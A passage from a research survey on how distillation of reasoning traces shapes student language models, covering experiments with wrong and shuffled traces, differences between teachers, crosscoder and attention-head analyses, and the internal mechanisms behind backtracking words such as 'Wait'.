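The collapse with fully random digits probably happens because no guess is then better than another. When 70% of digits are random, the original digit still appears 37% of the time and each of the others 7% of the time, so the original remains the best guess.

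Student models trained on shuffled traces began more than 92% of their responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider, so they had copied the words without learning when to use them. Removing such words from traces that were still in order preserved two thirds of the gain, so the rechecking itself seems to matter more than the words that introduce it.

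Shuffling the steps also affects content, since a step may then use a result that the trace has not yet derived. The experiment is better described as comparing errors within steps to broken links between them. Students tolerated the errors much better than the broken links.

### A way of proceeding

Yu and colleagues tested wrong traces on more students. They had Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then trained separate students on the 22,222 correct responses and the 25,778 incorrect ones. The table shows each student's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training with the standard loss.

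| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these students and both loss functions, accuracy after training on wrong traces was 97.7% of accuracy after training on correct ones. The Llama model kept less of its gain than the others did, about 79% with the standard loss.

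Yu and colleagues argue that students mainly learn how to break a problem down, link steps and sustain a long derivation. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points on its training problems when trained on traces with wrong answers, almost as much as the 23.3 points it gained from correct traces. If it had memorised the traces, it should have done badly on those problems. The variety of problems also mattered little, since 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with four each.

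In another test, Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on 444 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. It improved about as much as when it was trained on 3,000 random problems. Learning new answers to particular problems therefore explains little of the gain, although students may still learn general techniques that recur across traces.

Given the same text, students trained on correct traces and students trained on wrong traces also had nearly identical late-layer activations. Each scored only about 0.4 when compared with the base model, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

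Many of the wrong traces were nearly right. In one example, the teacher started a product at the wrong index but simplified it correctly from there. These results are consistent with Li, Cao and colleagues' finding that students tolerate local errors, but they do not show that students can learn from incoherent reasoning. The main traces were also fairly short, at 1,337 tokens on average. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with longer traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 46.5% with correct traces and 44.4% with wrong ones.

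### The same problems from two teachers

If students learn how their teacher works through a problem, the choice of teacher should matter even when every trace is correct. Li, Xi and colleagues collected correct traces for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems from R1-0528 and from gpt-oss-120b, an open model by OpenAI. All four of their students did better with the gpt-oss traces, by an average of about 5 points for the three Qwen students and 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 50.5% instead of 29.5%.

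By contrast, the training loss was lower on R1 traces, settling at 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 on gpt-oss traces. R1 traces contain more routine tokens that a student can easily predict, which lower the average. On words that mark a turn in the reasoning, the final losses were much closer, at 1.53 for R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss.

Li, Xi and colleagues used a language model to label the steps in a sample of traces. New ideas or alternative paths made up 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. R1 also moved more often from one new idea to another without working out the first. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern after training on R1 traces. Deleting a random 10% of steps from the training traces hurt students of gpt-oss more than students of R1, which suggests that many of R1's alternative paths were unnecessary.

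A filtering experiment gives more direct evidence. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% when trained on all the R1 traces, 59.6% with only the half that had the lowest share of steps containing words like "Perhaps", and 56.2% with the other half. Length does not explain the improvement, because removing the longest 20% of traces lowered the average to 54.5%. But filtering closed less than half of the 5.3-point gap between this student's scores with the two teachers, so other differences between the teachers' traces probably matter too.

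A teacher's traces may also suit some students better than others. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes measuring this by giving a student part of a correct trace and counting how often it finishes the solution.

### Which behaviours go with correct answers

Students can thus inherit habits that do not help them. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked for such habits in 15,282 responses from 15 models on six benchmarks. Eight of the models were "thinking" models and seven were comparison models, mostly instruction-tuned. GPT-4o marked whether each response showed any of nine behaviours. For each behaviour b, Nyandwi and colleagues then computed

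lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

The table shows how often six of the behaviours appeared on MATH500, and their lift across all three text benchmarks.

| Behaviour | Thinking models (%) | Comparison models (%) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 54.6 | 12.5 | +12.4 |
| Testing alternatives | 42.8 | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 43.5 | 8.1 | −13.9 |
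| Confidence that fits the reasoning | 66.1 | 67.9 | +79.6 |
| Using the right facts or framework | 78.9 | 74.4 | +80.3 |
| Noticing missing information | 52.6 | 36.8 | +52.7 |

The behaviours that thinking models show far more often have the least lift. The very high values lower in the table deserve caution, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling. It found well-fitted confidence in 84.7% of correct responses and only 0.6% of wrong ones, so that label may partly reflect whether the response was right. Labels such as "correcting an earlier step" depend more on visible wording.

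Hard questions produce more doubt and more errors. To control for this, Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight responses from the same model to each question. In the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, accuracy was almost the same whether or not a response expressed uncertainty, but it was 27 points higher in responses with self-correction. Among responses with a detected error, the difference was 39 points, so self-correction may help mainly after something has gone wrong.

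A prompting experiment suggests that too much doubt can lower accuracy. When Nyandwi and colleagues told the thinking model to express doubt at every step, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. When the prompt instead encouraged the three behaviours with high lift, accuracy rose to 90.6%. Each prompt changed several things at once, so the effect of any single behaviour remains unclear.

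R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the clearest case of distillation among the thinking models, but it has no matched partner in the study. Nyandwi and colleagues also tested the first checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, which had trained only on traces, to separate imitation from the later stages of training. It corrected itself in 34.5% of responses and expressed uncertainty in 33.1%, compared with 1.0% for both in the first Instruct checkpoint, so imitation alone can produce these habits. Because Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think checkpoint, the comparison also suggests that later training on short answers can almost eliminate them from a model's responses.

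## Features and attention heads that appear after distillation

Researchers look for features and attention heads that are active in the distilled model but missing from the base, to find out whether distillation creates new mechanisms or makes more use of existing ones. They have searched for the features with crosscoders, and for the heads by tracing which components influence the next token.

### A shared dictionary for two models

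Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen base models with their R1-Distill versions at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their crosscoder had 32,768 features and read the residual stream halfway through each network. Half of its 400 million training tokens came from R1's reasoning traces and half from general text.

At each token, feature k has a single activation fₖ, shared by both models, and two vectors, d_base for the base model and d_dist for the distilled one. Training minimises

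(squared reconstruction errors of both models) + Σₖ fₖ (‖d_base,k‖ + ‖d_dist,k‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of a vector. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once.

Baek and Tegmark then scored each feature by comparing the sizes of its two vectors:

score = ‖d_dist‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_dist‖)

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, a score near 1 means mainly the distilled model uses it, and a score near 0 means mainly the base model does. Most features scored close to 0.5. The average score was highest for the 14-billion-parameter pair, so larger distilled models may have more features of their own, but three pairs are too few to establish a trend.

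GPT-4o-mini labelled the 100 features at each end of the scale. The distilled end included self-reflection features, active where the model expresses doubt about its reasoning and corrects itself, and verification features, active where it checks a result. Some features at the base end were also active on reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark think these respond only to the word "wait", partly because manipulating them did not make the base model correct itself more often.

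### What the features do

Adding a single feature's vector could make the distilled model reason for much longer. Asked for 5 − 1, the unsteered model subtracted, checked the result by addition and stopped. The steered model worked through the problem with coins, a number line, fingers and apples, and kept expressing doubt about its answer. Steering with another feature, active near concluding statements, shortened a long, digressive trace about the sequence 16, 32, 48 to a few lines. Baek and Tegmark show these as single examples, without average lengths or accuracy, so it is unclear how reliably the steering works.

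They also ablated features linked to words that mark a kind of reasoning, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "However". They chose features that were often active on these words and scored above 0.5, which means that the feature's vector is larger in the distilled model. Switching these features off made the words much less likely in the distilled model but barely affected the base model. The selection favours that result, because switching off a feature removes more from the activations of the model where its vector is larger.

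### How a shared feature can look exclusive

A feature can score near 1 even if the base model also has it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways the sparsity penalty can cause this.

In the first case, the penalty shrinks a weak vector to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the base model and 1.2 in the distilled model, and its feature always has an activation of 1. For each model, the crosscoder picks the length x that minimises (s − x)² + x, where s is the concept's true strength in that model. The minimum is at x = s − 0.5, or at 0 if s is below 0.5, so the distilled model's vector has length 0.7 and the base model's has length 0. The feature therefore scores 1, although the true strengths would give 0.75.

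The same arithmetic supports Ma and colleagues' concern that sparse dictionaries pick up cue words. A recurring word with strength 3 keeps most of that strength, but if variation of the same total size is spread over 100 directions, each has a strength of 0.3 and the penalty removes them all. They prove a general version of this for sparse autoencoders. A dictionary trained this way is likely to keep the word "wait" and lose much of the varied reasoning around it.

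In the second, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1 and the activation is 2. A shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the loss. Two separate features, one for each model, add 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4, so sharing the feature doesn't lower the loss. Such a split would put one feature at each end of Baek and Tegmark's scale, which could also explain why they found reasoning features at the base end.

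In a crosscoder for two versions of Gemma 2, Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with almost the same direction. In about 60% of them, the two members were active mainly in different contexts, so the two versions represented the same concept but in different places.

To fix this, Minder and colleagues drop the penalty on length and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations in each batch of training text. A split pair then uses two of those activations instead of the one a shared feature would use, and training no longer pushes weak vectors to zero. They also test features that look exclusive by measuring how well the fine-tuned model's vector helps to reconstruct the other model's activations, relative to those of the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 confirms that the feature is exclusive. The table counts a feature as false if the ratio is above 0.6.

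| Fine-tuned model | Compared with | "Exclusive" features with length penalty | False | "Exclusive" features with fixed number | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | its base model | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | its base model | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | its base model | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Meditron3 2B, medicine | Gemma 2 2B, chat | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
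| Nemotron 1.5B, reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The last row comes closest to a recheck of the reasoning result. NVIDIA made the Nemotron model by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with reinforcement learning, and 58 of the 59 features that looked exclusive to Nemotron were not. But both models already write long traces, so one would expect few new features. None of the five comparisons is between a distilled model and its base.

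Baek and Tegmark's exclusive features therefore remain unconfirmed. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also reports many features around the word "Wait" that are exclusive to the reasoning model, again relying on a crosscoder to sort them. This uncertainty affects the steering examples less, because a feature can lengthen a trace whether or not the base model also has it.

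### Modelling the difference directly

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes another way to avoid mistaking shared features for features exclusive to one model: reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) object that shared concepts still end up in the reserved parts, and they instead model only the difference between the two networks.

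Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues replaced the MLPs in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with those of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained a small sparse network, called an adapter, alongside each base MLP to supply what that MLP lacked. Each adapter feature therefore represents part of the difference between the two models, although it may reflect only a slight change to a computation that the base model already performs.

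GPT-5-mini classified about 48% of the features as general language, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 9% as related to reasoning behaviour. With the whole adapter, the model averaged 55.2% on four benchmarks and wrote 7,216 tokens per response. The table shows the results of Hu and colleagues removing each class.

| Features removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length (tokens) |
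|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behaviour | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| General language | −2.7 | −2,240 |
| Technical content | −1.7 | −1,186 |

The reasoning features had by far the largest effect on length, but the language features affected accuracy almost as much as the reasoning features did. Looking only for reflection and verification features would miss much of what distillation changes in the MLPs.

A list of features may also describe some changes poorly. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a strategy for coordinating several mechanisms over a whole trace is hard to break down into separate features.

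### Finding new attention heads

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for new attention heads instead. They treat the model as a network whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with directed edges that carry one node's output into another's input. A circuit is the small part of this network that matters most for a given prediction.

To find it, they run the model on a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one and record u's output in each case, z_u and z′_u. The score of an edge is

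score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · (average gradient of L with respect to v's input)

where L measures how much the model's output probabilities change. The gradient gives the rate at which L changes as v's input changes, averaged over small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If u's output differs by 3 units and L changes by 0.2 per unit on average, the score is 0.6.

Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then removed the weaker ones. They call a head emergent if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the baseline's. Any cutoff can make a gradual change look sudden, since a head may lie just below the cutoff in one model and just above it in the other. As a check, they compared each head's importance on a continuous scale and saw a similar overall pattern.

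A more serious problem is that the choice of prompts may make the circuits partly reflect style. For a reasoning model, the clean prompt contains an opening such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt contains one from the baseline model, such as "To determine the molecular". For the baseline model, the two are swapped. A head that responds to conversational wording could therefore score highly without helping to solve the problem.

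### Lasting and temporary heads

On AIME 2024, the baseline circuit contained 56 heads. About two thirds of them, along with all the MLPs, remained in the circuit of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so distillation seems to extend the existing circuit more than it replaces it. The table shows how many new heads appeared after each kind of training.

| Training | New heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation by DeepSeek | 32 |
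| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same data set | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | 20 |

Park and colleagues ran the last three themselves and built a new circuit every 100 training steps. In fine-tuning, about half the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most lasted until the end. In reinforcement learning, heads appeared and disappeared, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training adds heads and removes those that don't raise the reward, but the evidence is a correlation.

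Fine-tuning also used a learning rate 40 times that of the main reinforcement-learning run. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, so this difference alone could produce more new heads. But reinforcement learning added many heads to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at an even lower learning rate, in a pattern closer to that of fine-tuning, so the contrast between the two kinds of training may depend on the model.

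Some of the 32 heads attributed to DeepSeek's distillation may instead reflect a mismatched baseline. Park and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the baseline, but DeepSeek started from the version without instruction tuning. Park and colleagues also compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its actual starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that attention in the first layer had become more important, but this analysis was too coarse to identify individual heads.

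More new heads do not necessarily mean better reasoning. After fine-tuning, the model failed more problems it had previously solved than it newly solved, often because it replaced short calculations with long, roundabout reasoning.

### Heads in a model with a thinking switch

Park and colleagues found no heads in Qwen3-8B that were active only with thinking on. With thinking off, the circuit contained many additional heads, which they interpret as compensating for the missing reasoning trace. On this account, turning thinking on or off selects a path through heads that both modes share.

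Removing the additional heads should lower accuracy if they compensate for something, but the results were mixed. With thinking off, removing 5 to 10 of them raised accuracy from 30.0% to 36.6% on AIME 2024 and from 13.3% to 20.0% on AIME 2025, a gain of two problems on each. Accuracy on AMC, an easier mathematics competition, fell from 67.4% to 61.4%. With thinking on, the model scored 80.0% and 73.3% on the two AIME sets, so removing heads closed little of the gap between the two modes. When Park and colleagues allowed up to 64 attempts per problem, the intact model did slightly better than the ablated one, possibly because the additional heads make its attempts more varied.

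The prompt's format also affects circuit size. When Park and colleagues left out the marker that opens the thinking block, the circuit of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B grew more complex. Head counts are therefore hard to compare between models that use different templates.

### Removing the heads

To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues set the output of 5 to 10 of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the baseline circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

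| Distilled model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | baseline heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | baseline heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
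| 7B | TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the reasoning heads lowered the AIME 2024 score by 3.4 points, or one problem out of thirty. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, measured 23.3% for the same model with all its heads intact, so sampling and test conditions can change the score by more than this ablation did. On AIME 2025, removing the reasoning heads lowered the score by three problems. But on GPQA and AMC, removing the baseline heads lowered the score more than removing the reasoning heads did.

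The larger model solved four more AIME 2024 problems without its reasoning heads, four more without the baseline heads, and three more without the TriviaQA heads. Much of this improvement may be chance because there are so few problems, but the results provide no evidence that the reasoning heads are necessary.

Setting a head's output to zero is also a harsh test, because it removes the head's average output, which later layers may rely on regardless of the problem. Replacing the output with its average is gentler. When Park and colleagues tried this in the 1.5B model, AMC accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50% whether they replaced the output of reasoning heads or baseline heads. They chose zeroing for the main experiments partly because the gentler method did not distinguish the groups well.

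The heads identified as emerging during the paper's own fine-tuning run appear to matter much more. Removing about ten of them reduced accuracy on MATH500 from 56.0% to 0.1%. However, 56.0% is the model's score before fine-tuning. If the heads were removed from that model, it already depended on them before fine-tuning.

Changing the strength of the heads did not give clearer results. Park and colleagues halved the output of one group of heads from reinforcement learning, and in a separate test increased it by 30%. Both changes raised accuracy on MATH500 and lowered it on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 3.3%.

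### Whether changes to attention are enough

Individual attention heads may matter little even if attention as a whole matters a lot. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed single heads at three layers of a distilled Llama-3.1-8B. The largest drop on GSM8K was about 3 points, and removing some heads slightly improved the score. The paper attributes reasoning to a small number of specialised heads, but such small drops would also fit a model in which many heads contribute to reasoning.

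Shao and Wu tested a larger part of the attention mechanism, the output projection, which is the matrix that combines the heads' results before they enter the residual stream. They replaced only this matrix in each layer of the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the corresponding matrix from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, or from two problems to six, and the average response grew from 2,421 to 5,418 tokens. Copying the MLPs instead produced repetitive nonsense. At 7 billion parameters, copying the output projection still lengthened the responses but did not notably improve accuracy.

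Hu and colleagues ran a similar test. Without the adapters, their model had all the attention heads of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but the MLPs of its base model. It averaged 29.4% on the four benchmarks and 1,237 tokens per response, compared with 55.2% and 7,216 tokens with the adapters. Almost a third of the responses without adapters broke down into repetition, so part of the drop in score may come from combining weights that were not trained together.

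Training avoids that mismatch because the adjusted weights can adapt to the fixed ones. Shao and Wu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces and compared the effects of updating different parts of the model. Every version that updated only some parts also updated the normalisation parameters, which rescale activations between components.

| Weights trained | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
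|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Input and output layers | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| The same, plus output projections | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| All | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, training only the output projections gave most or all of the gain from training the whole model, but on GPQA it gave about a third. Changes to attention alone can therefore produce much of the improvement. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where DeepSeek trained everything together, the learned behaviour also depends on the MLPs.

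## How distilled models come to backtrack

New features and heads show where a network changed, but not how the changes produce a particular behaviour. Backtracking is the behaviour researchers have followed most closely. A model backtracks when it abandons or rechecks its current line of reasoning, often after writing "Wait". Base models rarely do this, whereas R1-Distill models do it regularly. Distillation could build the behaviour from scratch or connect it to something the base model already represents.

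### A direction taken from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They ran the distilled model on 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to label the backtracking sentences in its traces. They then ran both models on these traces and recorded the residual stream at layer 10 of 32.

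Ward and colleagues took activations from tokens about 8 to 13 positions before each backtracking sentence, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The new "Wait" comes later in the trace, so these activations cannot simply reflect that word. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation over the whole data set from the mean at these positions.

The base model's vector and the distilled model's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of these models, would usually have a similarity within 0.03 of 0. Some similarity is unsurprising, though, because the distilled model started from the base model's weights and both models processed the same text.

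Ward and colleagues took one steering vector from the base model and one from the distilled model, added each to both models during generation, and counted how often "wait" and "hmm" appeared. Both vectors made the distilled model write these words much more often, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own. Neither vector had this effect on the base model.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something useful for backtracking, and that distillation teaches the model to use it. They don't know what it is. Ward, Lin and colleagues tested whether it represents uncertainty, and they describe those tests as inconclusive in a blog post about the work.

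### What the controls rule out

Ward and colleagues tested whether any disturbance makes a distilled model recheck its work. They tried adding random noise, the mean activation, or a scaled copy of the current activation. They also tried vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem, made with the method from the first steering vectors for reasoning behaviours. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. Noise made "wait" somewhat more common while the text stayed coherent, so a general response to disturbance may explain a small part of the effect.

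The base model's layer-10 vector seems to work through computations in the layers above it, rather than by directly raising the score of "Wait" without affecting any reasoning. Ward and colleagues checked for a direct effect with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. The layer-10 vector did not give high scores to "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering.

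The direction is a poor probe for backtracking. It is active across much of a trace, including where no backtracking follows, and is sometimes inactive where backtracking occurs. Steering with it works only at moderate or higher strength. Ward and colleagues suspect that the distilled model combines it with other signals. They tested only this one pair of models.

Counting words is also an imperfect measure of backtracking. When Ward and colleagues read the sentences their keyword method had flagged, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking without steering, but 48% under strong steering. Some of the extra "waits" may therefore not change the reasoning.

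A word count could also hide an effect in the base model. Suppose the vector raises the score of "Wait" by 3 in both models, which multiplies the odds of writing it by about 20. A probability of 2% in the distilled model would rise to 29%, but a probability of 0.01% in the base model would rise to only 0.2%, so the base model would still almost never write "Wait" even though the vector changed its score by the same amount. Comparing the score changes in the two models would distinguish a difference in starting probability from a new connection learned in distillation.

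### What a base model does with a suitable context

Other experiments suggest that base models can backtrack but rarely do so on their own. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, unaided, reconsidered its reasoning in only 0.6% of cases on MATH500. When it did, it sometimes used words such as "Reconsider", which a count of "wait" would miss.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the base model the beginnings of traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each cut off just before the distilled model had reflected. The base model now reflected in 18.6% of cases, still far less often than the distilled model, which reflects in almost all its responses. The comparison is slightly mismatched because DeepSeek built the distilled model from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The increase could also come partly from imitation, because a base model tends to continue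 text in the style it is given.

The word "Wait" can also prompt a correction. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gives models reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". Models can then recognise the mistake and revise the answer, and this ability appears during pretraining. This suggests that distillation can build on an existing ability to self-correct, and much of what it adds may be the tendency to write "Wait" at a suitable point.

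Zhu and colleagues also steered base models, but their results seem to conflict with those of Ward and colleagues. They built a steering vector by comparing the token just before "wait" with identical tokens, such as full stops, that were not followed by reflection. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised accuracy on MATH500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and average response length from 1,294 to 2,671 tokens.

These measurements show longer and better answers, but not that the base model backtracked more. The edit was also different. Instead of adding a fixed vector v to the activation h, Zhu and colleagues used

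h′ = h + α(h · v)v

With a positive α, this edit strengthens the activation's existing component along v. If that component is negative, the edit pushes the model away from reflection, so its results are hard to compare directly with those from adding a fixed vector.

### Features that promote or suppress "Wait"

A single direction mixes many possible causes. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* separates some of them with a crosscoder trained at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-Distill version. For each of the 32,768 features, the researchers estimated its contribution to the next word:

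contribution = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature set to zero)

A feature with a positive value promotes "wait", and one with a negative value suppresses it. Switching off each feature separately would take too many runs, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, as in the search for new attention heads. They averaged the estimates over 620 traces, each cut just before the first "wait", and examined the 50 strongest features of each kind.

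The base and distilled models share many of the features that promote backtracking and many of those that suppress it. Some suppressing features are exclusive to the base model, but no promoting features are. More surprisingly, more suppressing than promoting features are exclusive to the distilled model. The division between shared and exclusive features is uncertain because the crosscoder uses the length penalty that can make shared features look exclusive.

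Distillation plausibly strengthens the suppression of "Wait" as well as its promotion, because a student model must also learn when not to write the word. Students trained on shuffled traces failed to learn this.

The promoting features were mostly active on "wait" and "But". Strongly raising them often produced nothing but repeated "wait", and lowering them removed the word. Many of these features may therefore concern only the word itself. The suppressing features were more varied. Some were active at the end of a trace or at its final answer. When the researchers raised others during a problem about prime numbers, the model returned to its first approach, repeated that it didn't know, or drifted into unrelated facts.

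Those examples all come from one problem. In a broader test, the researchers steered four features separately during the first 100 tokens of 100 MATH500 responses. Without steering, accuracy was 81%. Steering with each of the three features that suppress "wait" gave accuracies of 79% to 84% and lengthened the median response by 21% to 39%. Steering with the one feature that promotes "wait" lowered accuracy to 61% and increased length by 45%. So features that lower the immediate probability of "wait" can still lengthen the reasoning.

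### Confidence after a proposed answer

The word "wait" can also introduce different kinds of rechecking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through a trace and looks for the point where it jumps. "Wait" tends to extend or change the reasoning before the jump, and usually introduces a check of a solution the model has already reached after it.

Checks of this second kind are common in larger models. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3 32B Think on five benchmarks. The researchers marked every sentence where the model proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed it about five to nine times on average.

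In the distilled model, a backtracking word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" followed 61.8% of mid-trace proposed answers and 1.9% of final ones. The figures were 52.2% and 0.9% for Qwen3, and 60.6% and 1.6% for Olmo. The word after a proposed answer is therefore a useful but incomplete sign of whether the model will continue.

Cheng and colleagues looked for two directions that might influence that word. To find the confidence direction, they interrupted the trace after each proposal and had the model complete a sentence rating its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the mean activation for low ratings from the mean for high ones. To find the commitment direction, they subtracted the mean activation at mid-trace proposals from the mean at final proposals.

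The table shows what happened when Cheng and colleagues steered a single token. The first number in each pair is for steering towards low confidence or further reasoning, and the second is for steering the opposite way. They built a separate version of each direction from each benchmark, and the table uses the best version for each task.

| Model | Direction | Change in probability of a backtracking word (points) | Change in stated confidence (0–9 scale) |
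|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | commitment | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | commitment | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | commitment | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |

The confidence direction changes backtracking about as much as the commitment direction does, but the commitment direction barely changes stated confidence. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Under the logit lens, the confidence direction favours words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, whereas the low end of the commitment direction favours "However" and "But".

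Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the confidence direction might only reflect position in the trace. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the average difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

The effect also extends beyond one word. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering the distilled model towards high confidence after a mid-trace proposal, it made 4.4 fewer later proposals on average. Steering it towards low confidence led to 3.3 more. Weaker steering towards high confidence, applied from the first token, shortened its responses by 20%, while average accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

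A direction built from a quite different task behaves similarly. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) uses conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The direction comes from comparing Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the part of the paragraph that satisfies the rule, once the player has found it. On competition mathematics problems, the activation along this direction falls sharply just before the model backtracks. Lowering it causes more backtracking, and raising it causes less. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether pretraining or later training creates this link.

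In Cheng and colleagues' study, activations along the confidence direction are higher at final proposals than at mid-trace ones in Qwen3 and Olmo, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.49. In the distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the correlation is zero. But in all three models, a backtracking word is more likely when activations are lower.

Both results can hold if the distilled model often continues after a confident proposal without using such a word. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which Qwen3 and Olmo also had, may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. The three models differ in many other ways, so comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would be a better test. Low confidence does not always make a model continue either, since some traces end with a remark that the model has spent long enough and will settle for its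 current answer.

### Errors that the trace does not correct

A model can also correct an error without visibly backtracking. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started traces with a deliberate arithmetic mistake and let the model continue. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs, uses 3 and 4 of them, and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text gives 3 + 4 as 6. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B carried the mistake through its trace to a total of $20, but then gave the correct answer, $18.

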